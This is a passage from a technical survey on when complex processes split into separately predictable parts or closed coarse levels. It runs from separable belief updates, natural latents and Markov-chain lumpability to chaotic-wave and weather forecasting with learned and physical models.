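Simon admits that nearly decomposable systems are extremely rare among all conceivable systems, but he thinks they are common in nature because complex systems form much faster from stable parts. He illustrates this with two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 pieces. One must assemble all the pieces in one go, while the other builds stable units of ten pieces, then joins these in tens. Whenever the phone rings, the unfinished assembly falls apart. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a call while a watchmaker is adding a piece, Simon estimates that the first watchmaker takes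 about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000.

Simon also considers another explanation, that systems without this structure may exist but escape notice because analysing them would take more memory and computation than people have. He thinks the first explanation is at least half the truth, but doesn't try to settle the matter. His own examples include an exception. Most prices in an economy depend mainly on a few other goods, but consumers buy from nearly every industry, so consumption is strongly linked to most of the economy.

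### When separate beliefs stay separate

With weak links, treating parts separately is approximately right. It can be exactly right even for parts that influence each other strongly, if the observer sees every signal that passes between them. Shai and colleagues express the condition through the table T(x) that an observer uses to update a belief after seeing the symbol x. A process with N factors is separable if, for every symbol,

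T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N(x).

The sign ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which here means that each entry in the joint table is the product of the factors' entries. For example, if the entry for one factor's move is 0.3 and the entry for another's is 0.5, the joint entry for both moves together is 0.15.

If the observer's beliefs about two factors start out separate, the joint belief is b₁ ⊗ b₂. After the symbol x, it becomes

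(b₁ ⊗ b₂)(T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x)) = b₁T₁(x) ⊗ b₂T₂(x),

apart from rescaling, which the observer can do for each factor separately. The new joint belief is again a product, and the same holds after every later symbol. The observer therefore never needs to write down the joint belief.

A belief over d states has d − 1 free numbers, because the probabilities must add up to one. Separate beliefs about factors with d₁, d₂, …, d_N states therefore take (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1) numbers, while a joint belief takes d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1. For five factors with three states each, separate beliefs take 10 numbers instead of 242.

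The condition allows factors to influence each other. Suppose one machine emits a letter, a or b, and a second machine follows one set of rules after an a and another after a b. The two machines' states may be correlated in the long run. But an observer who has seen the letter knows which rules the second machine is following, and knowing more about the first machine's state would not help predict the second. Shai and colleagues extend this to a chain of factors, where each factor's behaviour depends on the letters emitted by the factors before it. They also note that if the observer's beliefs about the factors start out slightly correlated, updating makes the correlation shrink towards zero.

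### Two bits and their exclusive-or

Separate beliefs can fail completely when a symbol depends on a combination of the factors. Take two hidden bits, A and B, each set by a fair coin, and an observer who sees only their exclusive-or. Suppose it is 1, so the bits differ:

| A and B | Joint belief before | Joint belief after | Product of the separate beliefs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
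| 01 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 11 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |

The joint belief has gone from two bits of uncertainty to one. But A and B are each still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so an observer who tracks each bit separately has learned nothing. If the next symbol reveals A, an observer who tracks them jointly also knows B, while the observer with separate beliefs still gives each value of B a probability of one half. When a third symbol reveals B, the observer with separate beliefs has a full bit of uncertainty about it that joint tracking would have avoided.

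The update table shows why this happens. A 1 rules out 00 and 11, so the table is

T(1) = P₀ ⊗ P₁ + P₁ ⊗ P₀,

where P₀ keeps the probability that a bit is 0 and removes the rest, and P₁ does the same for 1. No single product can replace this sum. To keep both 01 and 10, each factor's own table would have to keep both of its values, and the product would then keep 00 and 11 as well.

The same process does separate if the observer chooses different parts. Let C be the exclusive-or of A and B. A and C are independent fair bits, so seeing C doesn't change the observer's belief about A. The next symbol reveals A, and A and C together determine B. One failed division therefore doesn't show that a process has no separable parts. Ruling them out would require considering new ways to define the parts as well as new ways to group the original variables.

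Many processes fall between these extremes. Shai and colleagues constructed some by mixing a separable update with a small amount of an inseparable one. If the amount is small enough, the joint belief stays close to a product of separate beliefs, so keeping only the separate beliefs uses much less memory and loses little accuracy. Shai and colleagues used this trade-off to test whether trained transformers represent the joint belief or the separate ones.

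### Recovering modules from a single machine

An observer may have a working model of a process without knowing its parts. *From monoliths to modules* (Boyd, Nowak and colleagues, 2025) gives two procedures for finding those parts. It describes systems as transducers, machines with memory that turn an input sequence into an output sequence, possibly at random. A transducer's table gives the probability of each output and next memory state, given the current input and memory state. When one transducer feeds another and both outputs are visible, the joint table is the tensor product of their tables, so an observer can track their memories separately.

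In the gridworld example, an agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid. One transducer tracks the agent's column, which changes only when the agent moves left or right without hitting an edge. Another tracks its row in the same way. A third receives both positions and emits a reward. On a three-by-three grid, a single position tracker needs nine states, while the separate trackers need three each. On a 100-by-100 grid, the single tracker needs 10,000 states and the separate trackers need 100 each. This saving also depends on what the observer can see. If an observer saw only the rewards, and these depended on the row and column together, beliefs about the two could become dependent on each other, like those about A and B.

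The gridworld example shows how to build a system from modules. To find the modules in an existing system, Boyd and colleagues use two measures of whether one set of signals could be the input to a transducer that produces another. In both formulas, I[U; V | W] is the information that U and V share once W is known.

Intransducibility applies when the memory R is known as well as the inputs X and outputs Y. It adds up, over all times,

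I[future R and Y; past X, Y and R | present R, future X].

This quantity is zero exactly when the present memory contains everything from the past that matters for the future. If it is positive, the past also affects the future through something the proposed memory leaves out.

Acausality needs only the visible signals. It adds up, over all times,

I[past Y; future X | past X].

A machine cannot respond to inputs it hasn't received, so a positive acausality rules out X as the input and Y as the output. Suppose X is a series of fair coin tosses and Y repeats each toss one step later. The acausality is zero when X is the input and Y is the output. If the roles are swapped, the latest toss in X reveals the next value of Y, which adds one bit of acausality at every step. A machine could therefore turn X into Y, but not Y into X.

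To find the modules, the procedure searches for the smallest group of signals that a transducer could produce from all the others. It removes that group as a module, then repeats the search on what remains. When the memories are known, it also assigns some of them to each module and checks that the rest are enough for the remaining signals.

Boyd and colleagues work through this for an imaginary Mars rover with seven visible signals and four memories. They first separate out the camera images together with the rover's position, because the heater, battery and weather don't affect the terrain in view. The battery and the internal temperature must share a module, because the battery's efficiency depends on temperature and the heater depends on the battery. The weather forms another module, which leaves the motor and heater commands as inputs.

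Dividing a system this way does not have to use extra memory. Boyd and colleagues prove that if each module is the smallest optimal predictor of its own output, given its inputs, then the combined network is the smallest optimal predictor of all the outputs.

The procedure is harder to apply to real data. Both measures require the probabilities of long histories, and Boyd and colleagues' paper includes no experiments. Even the rover has 2,048 possible combinations of signals and memories, and a system with a hundred variables has about 10³⁰. When several groups are equally small, the final modules may depend on which one the procedure separates first. The signals must also come as a list of separate variables. The procedure can separate a camera from a voltmeter, but it wouldn't find two machines if a recorder had merged their letters into single symbols.

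The method also does not handle feedback. If two parts affect each other, neither is simply an input to the other, so the method will generally leave them together.

### Two machines in a feedback loop

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, prove that any joint process of two signals, X and Y, can come from two transducers in a feedback loop. The proof splits each step of the process into two:

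P(Xₜ, Yₜ | past) = P(Yₜ | past) × P(Xₜ | Yₜ, past).

One machine samples Yₜ using the first probability and sends it to the other, which samples Xₜ using the second. Each machine may store everything that both have emitted so far. Neither depends on future values, so both are valid transducers, and together they reproduce the process exactly.

Every process can be decomposed this way, so having such a decomposition is no evidence that a process is really made of parts. Ehrlich and colleagues conclude that the decomposition's usefulness depends on whether the factors are simple enough.

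An observer can track two machines with fewer numbers by keeping a separate belief about each instead of one joint belief. Suppose the first machine has r memory states, and the second has s memory states and can emit k symbols. The observer must also remember the second machine's latest symbol until the first machine has used it, so the second factor has s × k states. A joint belief then takes r × s × k − 1 numbers, while separate beliefs take (r − 1) + (s × k − 1). If r = 3, s = 2 and k = 2, the joint belief takes 11 numbers and the separate beliefs take 5.

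The difference in size between separate beliefs and a joint belief grows quickly as machines are added. In one example, a hub passes each agent's message to the next agent, and each agent has three memory states and three possible messages. For five agents, separate beliefs take 40 numbers and a joint belief takes 59,048. Separate beliefs work only if the observer sees every message, because hiding some can turn the updates into sums of products like the one for the exclusive-or.

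Feedback can also create memory that neither machine has alone. Suppose one machine copies its input, and the other copies its input 90 per cent of the time and reverses it otherwise. Neither stores anything, but when each machine's output becomes the other's input, they produce a sequence in which each symbol usually matches the one before.

These formulas compare joint and separate beliefs about the same two machines, so they don't show that the pair is simpler than every other description of the process. Suppose a hidden switch occasionally flips between two positions, and X and Y are both noisy readings of it. An observer can track the switch with one number, the probability that it is on. The two machines in the proof have no shared memory, so each has to estimate the switch's position from the record of both signals, and the decomposition stores the same estimate twice.

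Ehrlich and colleagues point out that a process may also have several factored descriptions. Two observers could then predict it equally well while dividing it into different parts.

### Parts that different observers would agree on

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, as stated in LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, has two parts. First, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much lower-dimensional than the system itself, and people's ordinary high-level concepts are summaries of this kind. Second, a wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same summaries.

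In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when one observer's concepts must be translatable into another's. Two observers, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observed quantities, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different unseen quantities, called latents. A latent satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are conditionally independent given its value. It satisfies redundancy if it can be determined from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A latent is natural if it satisfies both conditions.

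Suppose two people each write down the results of one shared dice roll and one private roll. The shared roll is a natural latent because it can be read from either note, and once it is known, neither note gives further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. The temperature can be determined from any large region of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant regions are independent.

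If Alice's latent is natural, she can always compute it from Bob's. Bob's latent satisfies mediation, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. Alice's latent can be computed from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Given Bob's latent, the two results are therefore independent, yet they are always equal. This is possible only if Bob's latent determines their common value, which is Alice's latent.

Conversely, only natural latents are guaranteed to have a translation. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent once X₁ is known, or he could use X₂. Alice can be sure of computing her latent from Bob's in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it, which is the redundancy condition. Wentworth and Lorell also prove approximate versions, in which a little uncertainty about the latent may remain.

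Many pairs of quantities have no exact natural latent, because one exists only if X₁ and X₂ exactly share some quantity and are otherwise independent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin, whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The bias satisfies mediation, but it can't be determined exactly from either batch. Whether heads or tails came up more often is nearly redundant, since the answer is the same for both batches about 98 per cent of the time. But it doesn't satisfy mediation, because the second batch will probably have more heads if the first had 900 than if the first had 510.

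The theory of approximate natural latents is still incomplete. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that redundancy approximately survives when a latent is replaced by a fresh random draw based on the observations. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that the proof was wrong. Lorell then proved that redundancy and mediation both approximately survive under a different measure of error, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025). *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes his continuing work with Gillen on whether a natural latent that involves some randomness always implies a nearly equally good one that the observations fully determine.

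A more basic objection is that the translation theorem assumes Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide their observations into X₁ and X₂. Suppose they both observe the bits A and B and their exclusive-or, C. If Alice puts A and B in one group and C in the other, the natural latent is C. If Bob puts A in one group and B and C in the other, the natural latent is A. Alice and Bob make identical predictions, but their natural latents are independent. The theorem doesn't explain how observers would come to agree on a division.

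The theorem also doesn't limit how much computation it takes to find a natural latent. Either of two long stretches of output from a pseudorandom generator is normally enough to determine the generator's internal state, and that state determines both stretches. The state is therefore a natural latent, but no practical observer could find it if the generator is secure.

Close agreement between two observers' predictions may not be enough either. Let X₁ be a million random bits. Alice believes that X₂ is a copy of X₁, except for a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that it is unrelated. Bob believes that X₂ is unrelated to X₁, except for a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance that it is a copy. Their predictions are at most 50 bits apart by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But Alice's approximate natural latent contains a million bits, and Bob's contains none.

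Wentworth and Lorell support the broader hypothesis with evidence that minds converge. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests they have already picked out the likely meanings. Different neural networks also develop similar internal representations, and researchers can sometimes merge networks or graft part of one onto another. But people have similar senses, and most of these networks learned from text and images that people made, so their agreement could come from this common background as well as from the structure of the world. Convergence between observers with very different senses and data would be stronger evidence.

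## When a partial or coarse view can be predicted from itself

People rarely observe every detail of a process. They group states together, such as by counting both rain and snow as bad weather, or they see only some of the signals. Such a coarse level has closure if its own past predicts its future as well as the full detail would. Most ways of grouping the states of a random process do not give a closed level, though many scientists expect closed levels to be common in nature. A process with three states is enough to show what closure requires.

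### Merging two states

Suppose a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one, has the states A, B1 and B2. From A, it stays with probability 0.5, moves to B1 with probability 0.2 or moves to B2 with probability 0.3. From B1 or B2, it either moves to A or stays where it is. An observer sees only whether the process is in A or in one of the B states.

If B1 and B2 both move to A with probability 0.4, the observer can merge them into a single state B and still predict A equally well, because knowing the exact state would not change that probability.

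But suppose B2 moves to A with probability 0.1 instead. When the process has just entered B, it is in B1 with probability 0.4 and in B2 with probability 0.6, so the chance that A comes next is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.22. With each further step in B, the process is more likely to be in B2, and the chance of A falls to 0.19, then 0.17, and so on towards 0.1. Each length of stay gives a different forecast, so the merged process has infinitely many causal states, although the full process has only three.

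A Markov chain is lumpable for a given grouping of its states if the merged process is also a Markov chain. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) gives the exact condition, which John Kemeny and Laurie Snell proved. For any two groups, every state in the first must have the same total probability of moving into the second. In Kemeny and Snell's example of weather in the Land of Oz, rain and snow can merge into bad weather because a nice day follows each with probability 1/4. Nice days and rain can't merge, because snow follows half of all nice days but only a quarter of rainy ones.

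### Three kinds of closure

In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) look for coarse levels that behave like software, which gives the same results whatever the individual electrons in the computer are doing. For each coarse process, they define an epsilon-machine, which groups coarse pasts that give the same predictions for the coarse future, and an upsilon-machine, which groups detailed pasts in the same way. The upsilon-machine's states are the distinctions in the full process that matter for predicting the coarse future, whether or not a coarse observer can see them.

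When B1 and B2 both move to A with probability 0.4, the two machines have the same two states, A and B. When the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, the upsilon-machine has three states and the epsilon-machine has infinitely many. Rosas and colleagues use these machines to define three kinds of closure:

| Kind of closure | Condition |
|---|---|
| Informational | The detailed past adds nothing to what the coarse past tells an observer about the coarse future |
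| Causal | The epsilon-machine and the upsilon-machine have equivalent states |
| Computational | Merging causal states of the full process gives the causal states of the coarse one |

In symbols, informational closure means that

I[detailed past; coarse future] = I[coarse past; coarse future]

for a stretch of future of any length. Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure are equivalent. If the coarse past predicts as well as the detailed past, both machines are smallest optimal predictors of the same future, and such a predictor is unique.

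Informational closure also implies computational closure, as long as the coarse value depends only on the present detailed state. The reverse is false. Suppose each detailed state contains the results of the current coin toss and the next one, but the observer sees only the current result. The coarse record is a sequence of fair coin flips, whose epsilon-machine has a single state. Merging all the causal states of the full process gives the same machine, so the level is computationally closed. But anyone who knew the detailed state could predict the next toss with certainty, so the level is not informationally closed.

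Computational closure is also more fragile than informational closure, because it can depend on how the process starts. If the process always started in a state whose next toss was heads, the coarse record would no longer begin like a series of fair coin tosses. Informational closure depends mostly on the transition probabilities, so it still holds if the starting state changes.

The word "causal" suggests that someone could control the coarse level without attending to the details. Rosas and colleagues say this is guaranteed only if the detailed record captures the whole system. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) also notes that closure in past observations does not guarantee closure after an intervention. For example, B1 and B2 can be merged as long as both move to A with probability 0.4, but not after an intervention changes that probability for B1 alone.

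### A gas and a memory network

The Ehrenfest model describes a gas of n molecules in a container with two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the left chamber, the count falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities don't depend on which molecules are in the left chamber, so Rosas and colleagues conclude that the count is closed in all three senses. For 40 molecules, a simulation of the count needs 41 states instead of the about 1.1 trillion needed to track each molecule's chamber.

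Their other main example is a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory. Its neurons are either on (+1) or off (−1), and it tends to move from a partial or noisy pattern towards the most similar stored pattern. If pᵢ is the value of neuron i in a stored pattern and xᵢ is its present value, the overlap with that pattern is the average of pᵢxᵢ over all neurons. The standard rule for setting the connections makes the input to each neuron a weighted sum of these overlaps. The overlaps therefore determine the probability of every possible next state, and so of the next overlaps. If a network stores five patterns, its five overlaps predict which one it will retrieve as well as its full state does.

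In both models, much of the detail has no effect on the coarse level, which is less common than the examples may suggest. Rosas and colleagues also show that the energy of a magnet is closed if swapping any two spins leaves it unchanged, as when every spin interacts equally with every other. On a square grid where only neighbours interact, the energy is not closed. Two separate reversed spins have the same energy as a two-by-two block of reversed spins, because each arrangement creates eight mismatched pairs of neighbours. Flipping one of the separate spins back removes four mismatches, but no single flip reduces the number for the block.

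### How common are closed levels?

The best general argument that closed levels are common comes from symmetry. A process has a symmetry if its states can be relabelled without changing any of the transition probabilities. Rosas (2025) proves in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* that grouping all the states that such relabellings can turn into one another always gives a closed level. Two states in the same group must have the same chance of entering any other group, because the relabelling that turns one into the other only rearranges states within each group.

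A process can have a hierarchy of closed levels. In the Ehrenfest gas, treating all the molecules as interchangeable gives one closed level, the total count. Dividing the molecules into two sets and treating them as interchangeable only within each set gives a more detailed closed level, made up of two counts.

Symmetry is sufficient for closure but not necessary. In the three-state chain, A moves to B1 with probability 0.2 and to B2 with probability 0.3, so swapping the labels B1 and B2 changes the process. Merging B1 and B2 still gives a closed level whenever both move to A with the same probability.

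Rosas tested the idea on Hopfield networks of 400 neurons that stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Some of the coarse views kept track of which letter it was but ignored part or all of its orientation. These views predicted their own values 250 steps later much better than random groupings with the same number of values did. This supports the idea that symmetry is a good guide to finding closed coarse views. The random groupings were typically not closed, which supports the claim that most coarse views are not.

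Rosas and colleagues call lumpability the exception, not the rule. Geiger and Temmel (2012), in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability*, cite a proof by Leonid Gurvits and James Ledoux that lumpable chains are "nowhere dense", even when the merged process is allowed to depend on several recent symbols. Any region of possible transition tables, however small, contains a smaller region with no lumpable tables. The three-state chain, for example, is lumpable only if two probabilities are exactly equal, which randomly chosen numbers almost never are. *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) also notes that merging states typically destroys the Markov property.

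The proof that lumpable chains are rare covers all possible transition tables, but the tables found in nature aren't a random sample of these. Molecules of the same gas, for example, have equal transition probabilities because they are physically interchangeable. The symmetry argument is weaker for systems whose parts differ, such as economies. Rosas and colleagues describe a simulation of refugees in which, under certain conditions, the number of people at each location is closed. The simulation then needs much less computation, but this works because the simulated people are interchangeable, which real refugees are not.

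Exact closure is also a stricter standard than most forecasters need. If B1 moves to A with probability 0.4 and B2 with probability 0.39, predicting the merged process perfectly still requires unlimited memory. But knowing the exact state would reduce the uncertainty about the next symbol by less than 0.0001 bits. The proof that lumpable chains are rare doesn't show how common nearly lumpable chains are. *Approximate lumpability for Markovian agent-based models using local symmetries* (2018) studies groupings that nearly meet the condition in models of many interacting agents.

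In *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems* (2015), Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues judge a coarse description by how accurately it predicts a chosen quantity, such as the centre of a flock of birds, and by how much computation it takes. They don't require the description to be closed, meaning predictable from itself, so one that is slightly wrong but takes very little computation may be better than a closed one. They observe that good descriptions often come close to being Markov chains anyway.

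A closed level may also be useless, as with many of the 240 cellular automata that Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained. Rosas and colleagues compare how two rules on a ring of cells affect the parity of the number of 1s, meaning whether that number is even or odd. Under rule 60, the mirror image of rule 102, each cell affects exactly two cells at the next step, so the number of 1s is always even after the first step. Parity is therefore closed, but it never varies. Under rule 150, each cell affects three cells, so parity stays the same as in the starting row and preserves one bit of information about it. Rosas and colleagues distinguish such cases by comparing the epsilon-machines for parity, which have one state under rule 60 and two under rule 150.

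Symmetry is therefore a reason to look for closed levels in any system with many interchangeable parts, but we can't assume from it that a convenient grouping or a partial record will be closed.

### When hiding signals makes prediction harder

A coarse view can take more memory to predict than the full process. Ehrlich and colleagues showed this with two agents in a feedback loop. An observer who sees every signal can keep a separate belief about each agent. Each agent has five internal states and emits one of three symbols. The symbol it receives rearranges its states in an almost fixed way. The symbol it emits indicates, with some noise, which of three groups its new state belongs to.

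An observer who sees both agents' symbols needs at most 18 numbers for the separate beliefs, compared with 74 for a joint belief. In practice, 8 dimensions account for 95 per cent of the variation in the separate beliefs. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid either agent's symbols, the observer had fewer symbols to predict, but it took about 22 dimensions to account for the same share of the variation in its beliefs.

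The increase occurs because the observer can no longer store the beliefs separately. A joint belief takes 23 dimensions even when both agents' symbols are visible. Hiding one agent's symbol generally entangles the beliefs, as in the exclusive-or example, because the observer has to add up the updates for all three possible symbols.

Ehrlich and colleagues then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on five random versions of the process. For each version, one network saw both agents' symbols and two others each saw only one agent's. All 15 networks came very close to the best possible predictions. The table compares the number of dimensions that account for 95 per cent of the variation in the optimal beliefs and in the networks' final-layer activity:

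| Visible symbols | Optimal beliefs | Trained networks, average | Trained networks, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 8 | 16 | 10–21 |
| One agent only | about 22 | 27 | 12–42 |

In all ten comparisons within the same version of the process, the network that saw less used more dimensions, by between 2 and 21. This difference disappeared when the threshold was lowered from 95 to 80 per cent of the variation, where the average was about six dimensions in every case. The extra dimensions therefore carry a small share of the networks' activity. The networks that saw both agents also used twice as many dimensions as the optimal beliefs require, so the count is only a rough measure of the beliefs inside them.

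These results are consistent with the successes of coarse-graining, because the effect of a coarse view depends on which details it leaves out. Counting the molecules in a chamber leaves out their identities, which don't affect the count, but hiding an agent's symbols leaves out the signals that determine how the other agent's state changes. At a closed level, merging causal states of the full process gives the causal states of the coarse process, so the coarse process never has more of them than the full one, though it may when a signal is hidden.

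When observations are noisy, detail can be useful even if the coarse level is closed. Rosas considers an observer of the Ehrenfest gas who gets an unreliable reading of each molecule's position. For 50 molecules, updating the full belief about their positions once would take a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second about 40,000 years. An observer who uses only the total number of "left" readings can update a belief about the count almost instantly, but the totals discard some evidence about the count. For example, a molecule that reads "left" nine times in a row is probably on the left, and this observer can't use that information. The coarse belief is therefore less accurate, but it is the only practical choice.

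### Testing for closure in data

To test for closure, an observer can compare how uncertain the next coarse symbol is with and without the detailed record. For the three-state chain with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the uncertainty is:

| What the observer knows | Uncertainty about the next coarse symbol (bits) |
|---|---|
| Whether the process is now in A or B | 0.682 |
| The whole past record of A and B | 0.674 |
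| The exact present state | 0.643 |

The last two figures differ by 0.031 bits, so the merged process is not closed. When B1 and B2 both move to A with probability 0.4, all three figures are 0.984 bits. Geiger and Temmel prove that the first and last figures are equal exactly when the merged process is a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities from any start. Their proof assumes that the original chain can reach every state from every other, does not move in a fixed cycle, and has settled into its long-run frequencies.

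This test requires more than the coarse record. A sequence that looks like fair coin flips might come from a real coin, or from the process whose detailed states contain the next toss. Closure isn't proven even when the coarse sequence has a short memory. Geiger and Temmel give a four-state chain whose merged version can be predicted as well from its last two symbols as from its whole past, leaving 0.733 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol. Rosas and colleagues point out that knowing the exact state would reduce this to 0.552 bits.

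In a large system, the same detailed state may never occur twice, so an observer can't estimate these uncertainties by counting. One alternative is to train one predictor on the coarse past and another on the detailed past, then compare their forecasts on new data. The data must be new because a predictor trained on thousands of details will fit some that match the training data only by chance. If the detailed predictor does better, the level is probably not closed. If it does no better, the level may be closed, or training may have missed the relevant details, as it would miss the internal state of a pseudorandom generator.

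Finding a closed level is harder than testing one, because even ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways. Rosas and colleagues list algorithms that find exact or approximate groupings without trying them all, and propose applying them to a process's causal states instead of its raw states. The main obstacle is estimating the causal states from data. Their case studies all use models whose rules are known.

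## Which real-world prediction problems separate

The exact results on closure and separability apply to processes whose rules we know. Weather forecasters and social scientists have incomplete and inexact measurements and limited time to compute. Their forecasts can fail because information is missing, small errors grow, or nobody can reach the answer faster than by following the process step by step, and each of these causes needs a different remedy.

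### Three causes of failure

Information is missing when the future depends on something the predictor never receives. More precise measurements of the same quantities won't supply the missing information, but a new kind of measurement may.

Sensitivity to initial conditions can ruin a forecast even when the predictor measures everything that matters. In a chaotic system, a small error grows on average like e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time. If the error starts at size δ and the forecast becomes useless when it reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for

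T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely therefore adds only 2.3 Lyapunov times, however good the measurements already are.

When a process has no computing shortcut, someone who knows the rule and the exact starting state still has to work through the steps, so only more computing can help. This seems to be the case for rule 30's middle column.

A poorly trained model can make errors that look like any of these. Kong (2026) points out in *Spatial Context or Memory?* that comparing trained models with each other can't show whether their errors come from faults in the models or from missing information. Kong therefore began with a system simple enough for the best possible forecast to be calculated, and checked that trained models came within 1 per cent of it.

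*Mastering Uncertainty* attributes much of what people call unpredictable to ignorance, including poor models and badly framed questions. This explanation fits some of the following cases much better than others.

### Chaos spread over space

The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation describes irregular waves, such as those on a flame front:

∂u/∂t = −u ∂u/∂x − ∂²u/∂x² − ∂⁴u/∂x⁴.

Here u is the height of the wave at position x. The second-derivative term adds energy and the fourth-derivative term removes it. The wave is chaotic, but its rate of change at any point depends only on its shape near that point.

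In *Model-Free Prediction of Large Spatiotemporally Chaotic Systems from Data*, Pathak, Hunt and colleagues (2018) used this to divide the forecast among 64 small predictors. They recorded the wave at 512 points. Each predictor forecast 8 of them one step ahead from the values at those 8 points and at 6 more on either side, then used its own and its neighbors' forecasts as input for the next step. Each predictor was a reservoir computer, a fixed random network (5,000 units in this case) in which training adjusts only the output weights.

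The combined forecast stayed accurate for about 8 Lyapunov times, or roughly 350 steps. Pathak and colleagues also ran the true equation from the predictors' slightly wrong starting state, and this forecast lasted only a little longer. The main limit was therefore the growth of the initial error.

When Pathak and colleagues made the system eight times as long and used eight times as many predictors, the forecasts were about as good as before. If the same equation holds everywhere, one trained predictor can be copied to every position. When they added a weak force that varied with position, identical copies failed, but separately trained predictors still worked.

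Later studies confirm that dividing the system helps. *Improving the prediction of spatio-temporal chaos* (Fleddermann, Parlitz and Wellecke, 2025) found that forecasts from a single reservoir of up to 8,000 units lasted less than 5 Lyapunov times on average on a shorter line. Eight linked reservoirs, each receiving a compressed version of its local input, reached about 10 in an example run. The best neighbourhood extended 5 to 8 grid points to each side, about the distance over which the wave's correlation first falls to zero and then to its most negative value. A wider neighbourhood gave each predictor more inputs and made the forecasts worse. In a *Kolmogorov-Arnold Reservoir Computing* (2026) benchmark, forecasts from 64 linked reservoirs lasted about 7 Lyapunov times on a line of length 200.

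Dividing the system can also reduce the memory needed. In *Data-driven prediction of large-scale spatiotemporal chaos with distributed low-dimensional models*, Constante-Amores, Linot and Graham (2024) replaced 500 values with ten patches of 12 variables, and let each patch respond only to its neighbours. The model followed the true wave closely for about 20 time units, or roughly two Lyapunov times. A single model with the same total of 120 variables couldn't accurately reproduce even the starting state, although the wave's long-run behaviour is thought to need only about 100 variables.

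Like the cells of an automaton, these patches can be predicted separately for only one step at a time. The predictors work over 8 Lyapunov times because they keep exchanging signals.

Kong measured how much a predictor's error grows when it sees only a narrow window. Past readings from inside the window can sometimes replace readings from outside it, because they already show earlier effects of the surroundings. This fails when the flow carries new material in. In a simple system that drifted by a tenth of a grid point per step, eight past readings removed about half of the extra error for a forecast one step ahead, but only 1 per cent for a forecast eight steps ahead, which depended on upstream material that the window had never contained. For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky wave, by contrast, past readings in narrow windows removed a larger share of the total error at longer range, which Kong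 links to the wave's instability.

### Weather

Physics-based weather models apply the equations of fluid motion to a grid covering the globe. The model used by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has nearly 900 million grid points and advances 450 seconds at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 1,920 steps. Learned models are neural networks trained on decades of reconstructed past weather. They usually advance six hours or more at a time. A ten-day forecast then takes at most 40 steps, although each step passes through many network layers. Learned models also store fewer numbers to describe the atmosphere. A small version of GraphCast, for example, uses about 5 million for each moment.

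*WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compares physical, learned and hybrid models from 11 forecasting institutions, using 122 ten-day forecasts from 2024. For temperature about five and a half kilometres up, several learned models had errors similar to those of ECMWF's physical model, which was the most accurate physical model when each centre used its own starting data. ECMWF's learned model had even smaller errors. Large-scale weather can therefore be predicted without computing most of the 1,920 steps.

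By day ten, forecasts from every learned model in the comparison had lost detail, with too little wind energy at scales below about 2,000 km. Squared error counts a misplaced storm twice, once where the storm should be and once where the model put it, so a model trained to minimise squared error scores better by blurring the storm. The Chinese weather service's model had the lowest errors after day seven, but its forecasts were also the most blurred.

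Forecasters also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show the range of likely outcomes. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) reports that ECMWF's learned ensemble is ten times faster than its physical one and uses about a thousandth of the energy. It also found that the physical ensemble was substantially better before statistical correction, which narrowed the gap. *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues, 2026) found that the learned ensemble was better for temperature and for winds high in the atmosphere, but worse for wind near the ground.

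Polichtchouk and colleagues also divided the forecast by scale, using a learned ensemble to steer patterns wider than about 2,000 km in the physical model, which still calculated everything smaller. In 207 forecasts between October 2025 and May 2026, this hybrid extended useful predictions by about half a day outside the tropics and up to two days within them, compared with the physical model alone. It extended predictions of tropical cyclone tracks by 12 to 24 hours. The learned ensemble alone predicted tracks best, but it underestimated the storms' peak winds by 23 to 30 knots, compared with 10 to 15 for the hybrid, probably in large part because its grid is coarser. In tests at lower resolution, steering smaller patterns as well added little benefit, so most of the improvement came from a small set of large-scale signals.

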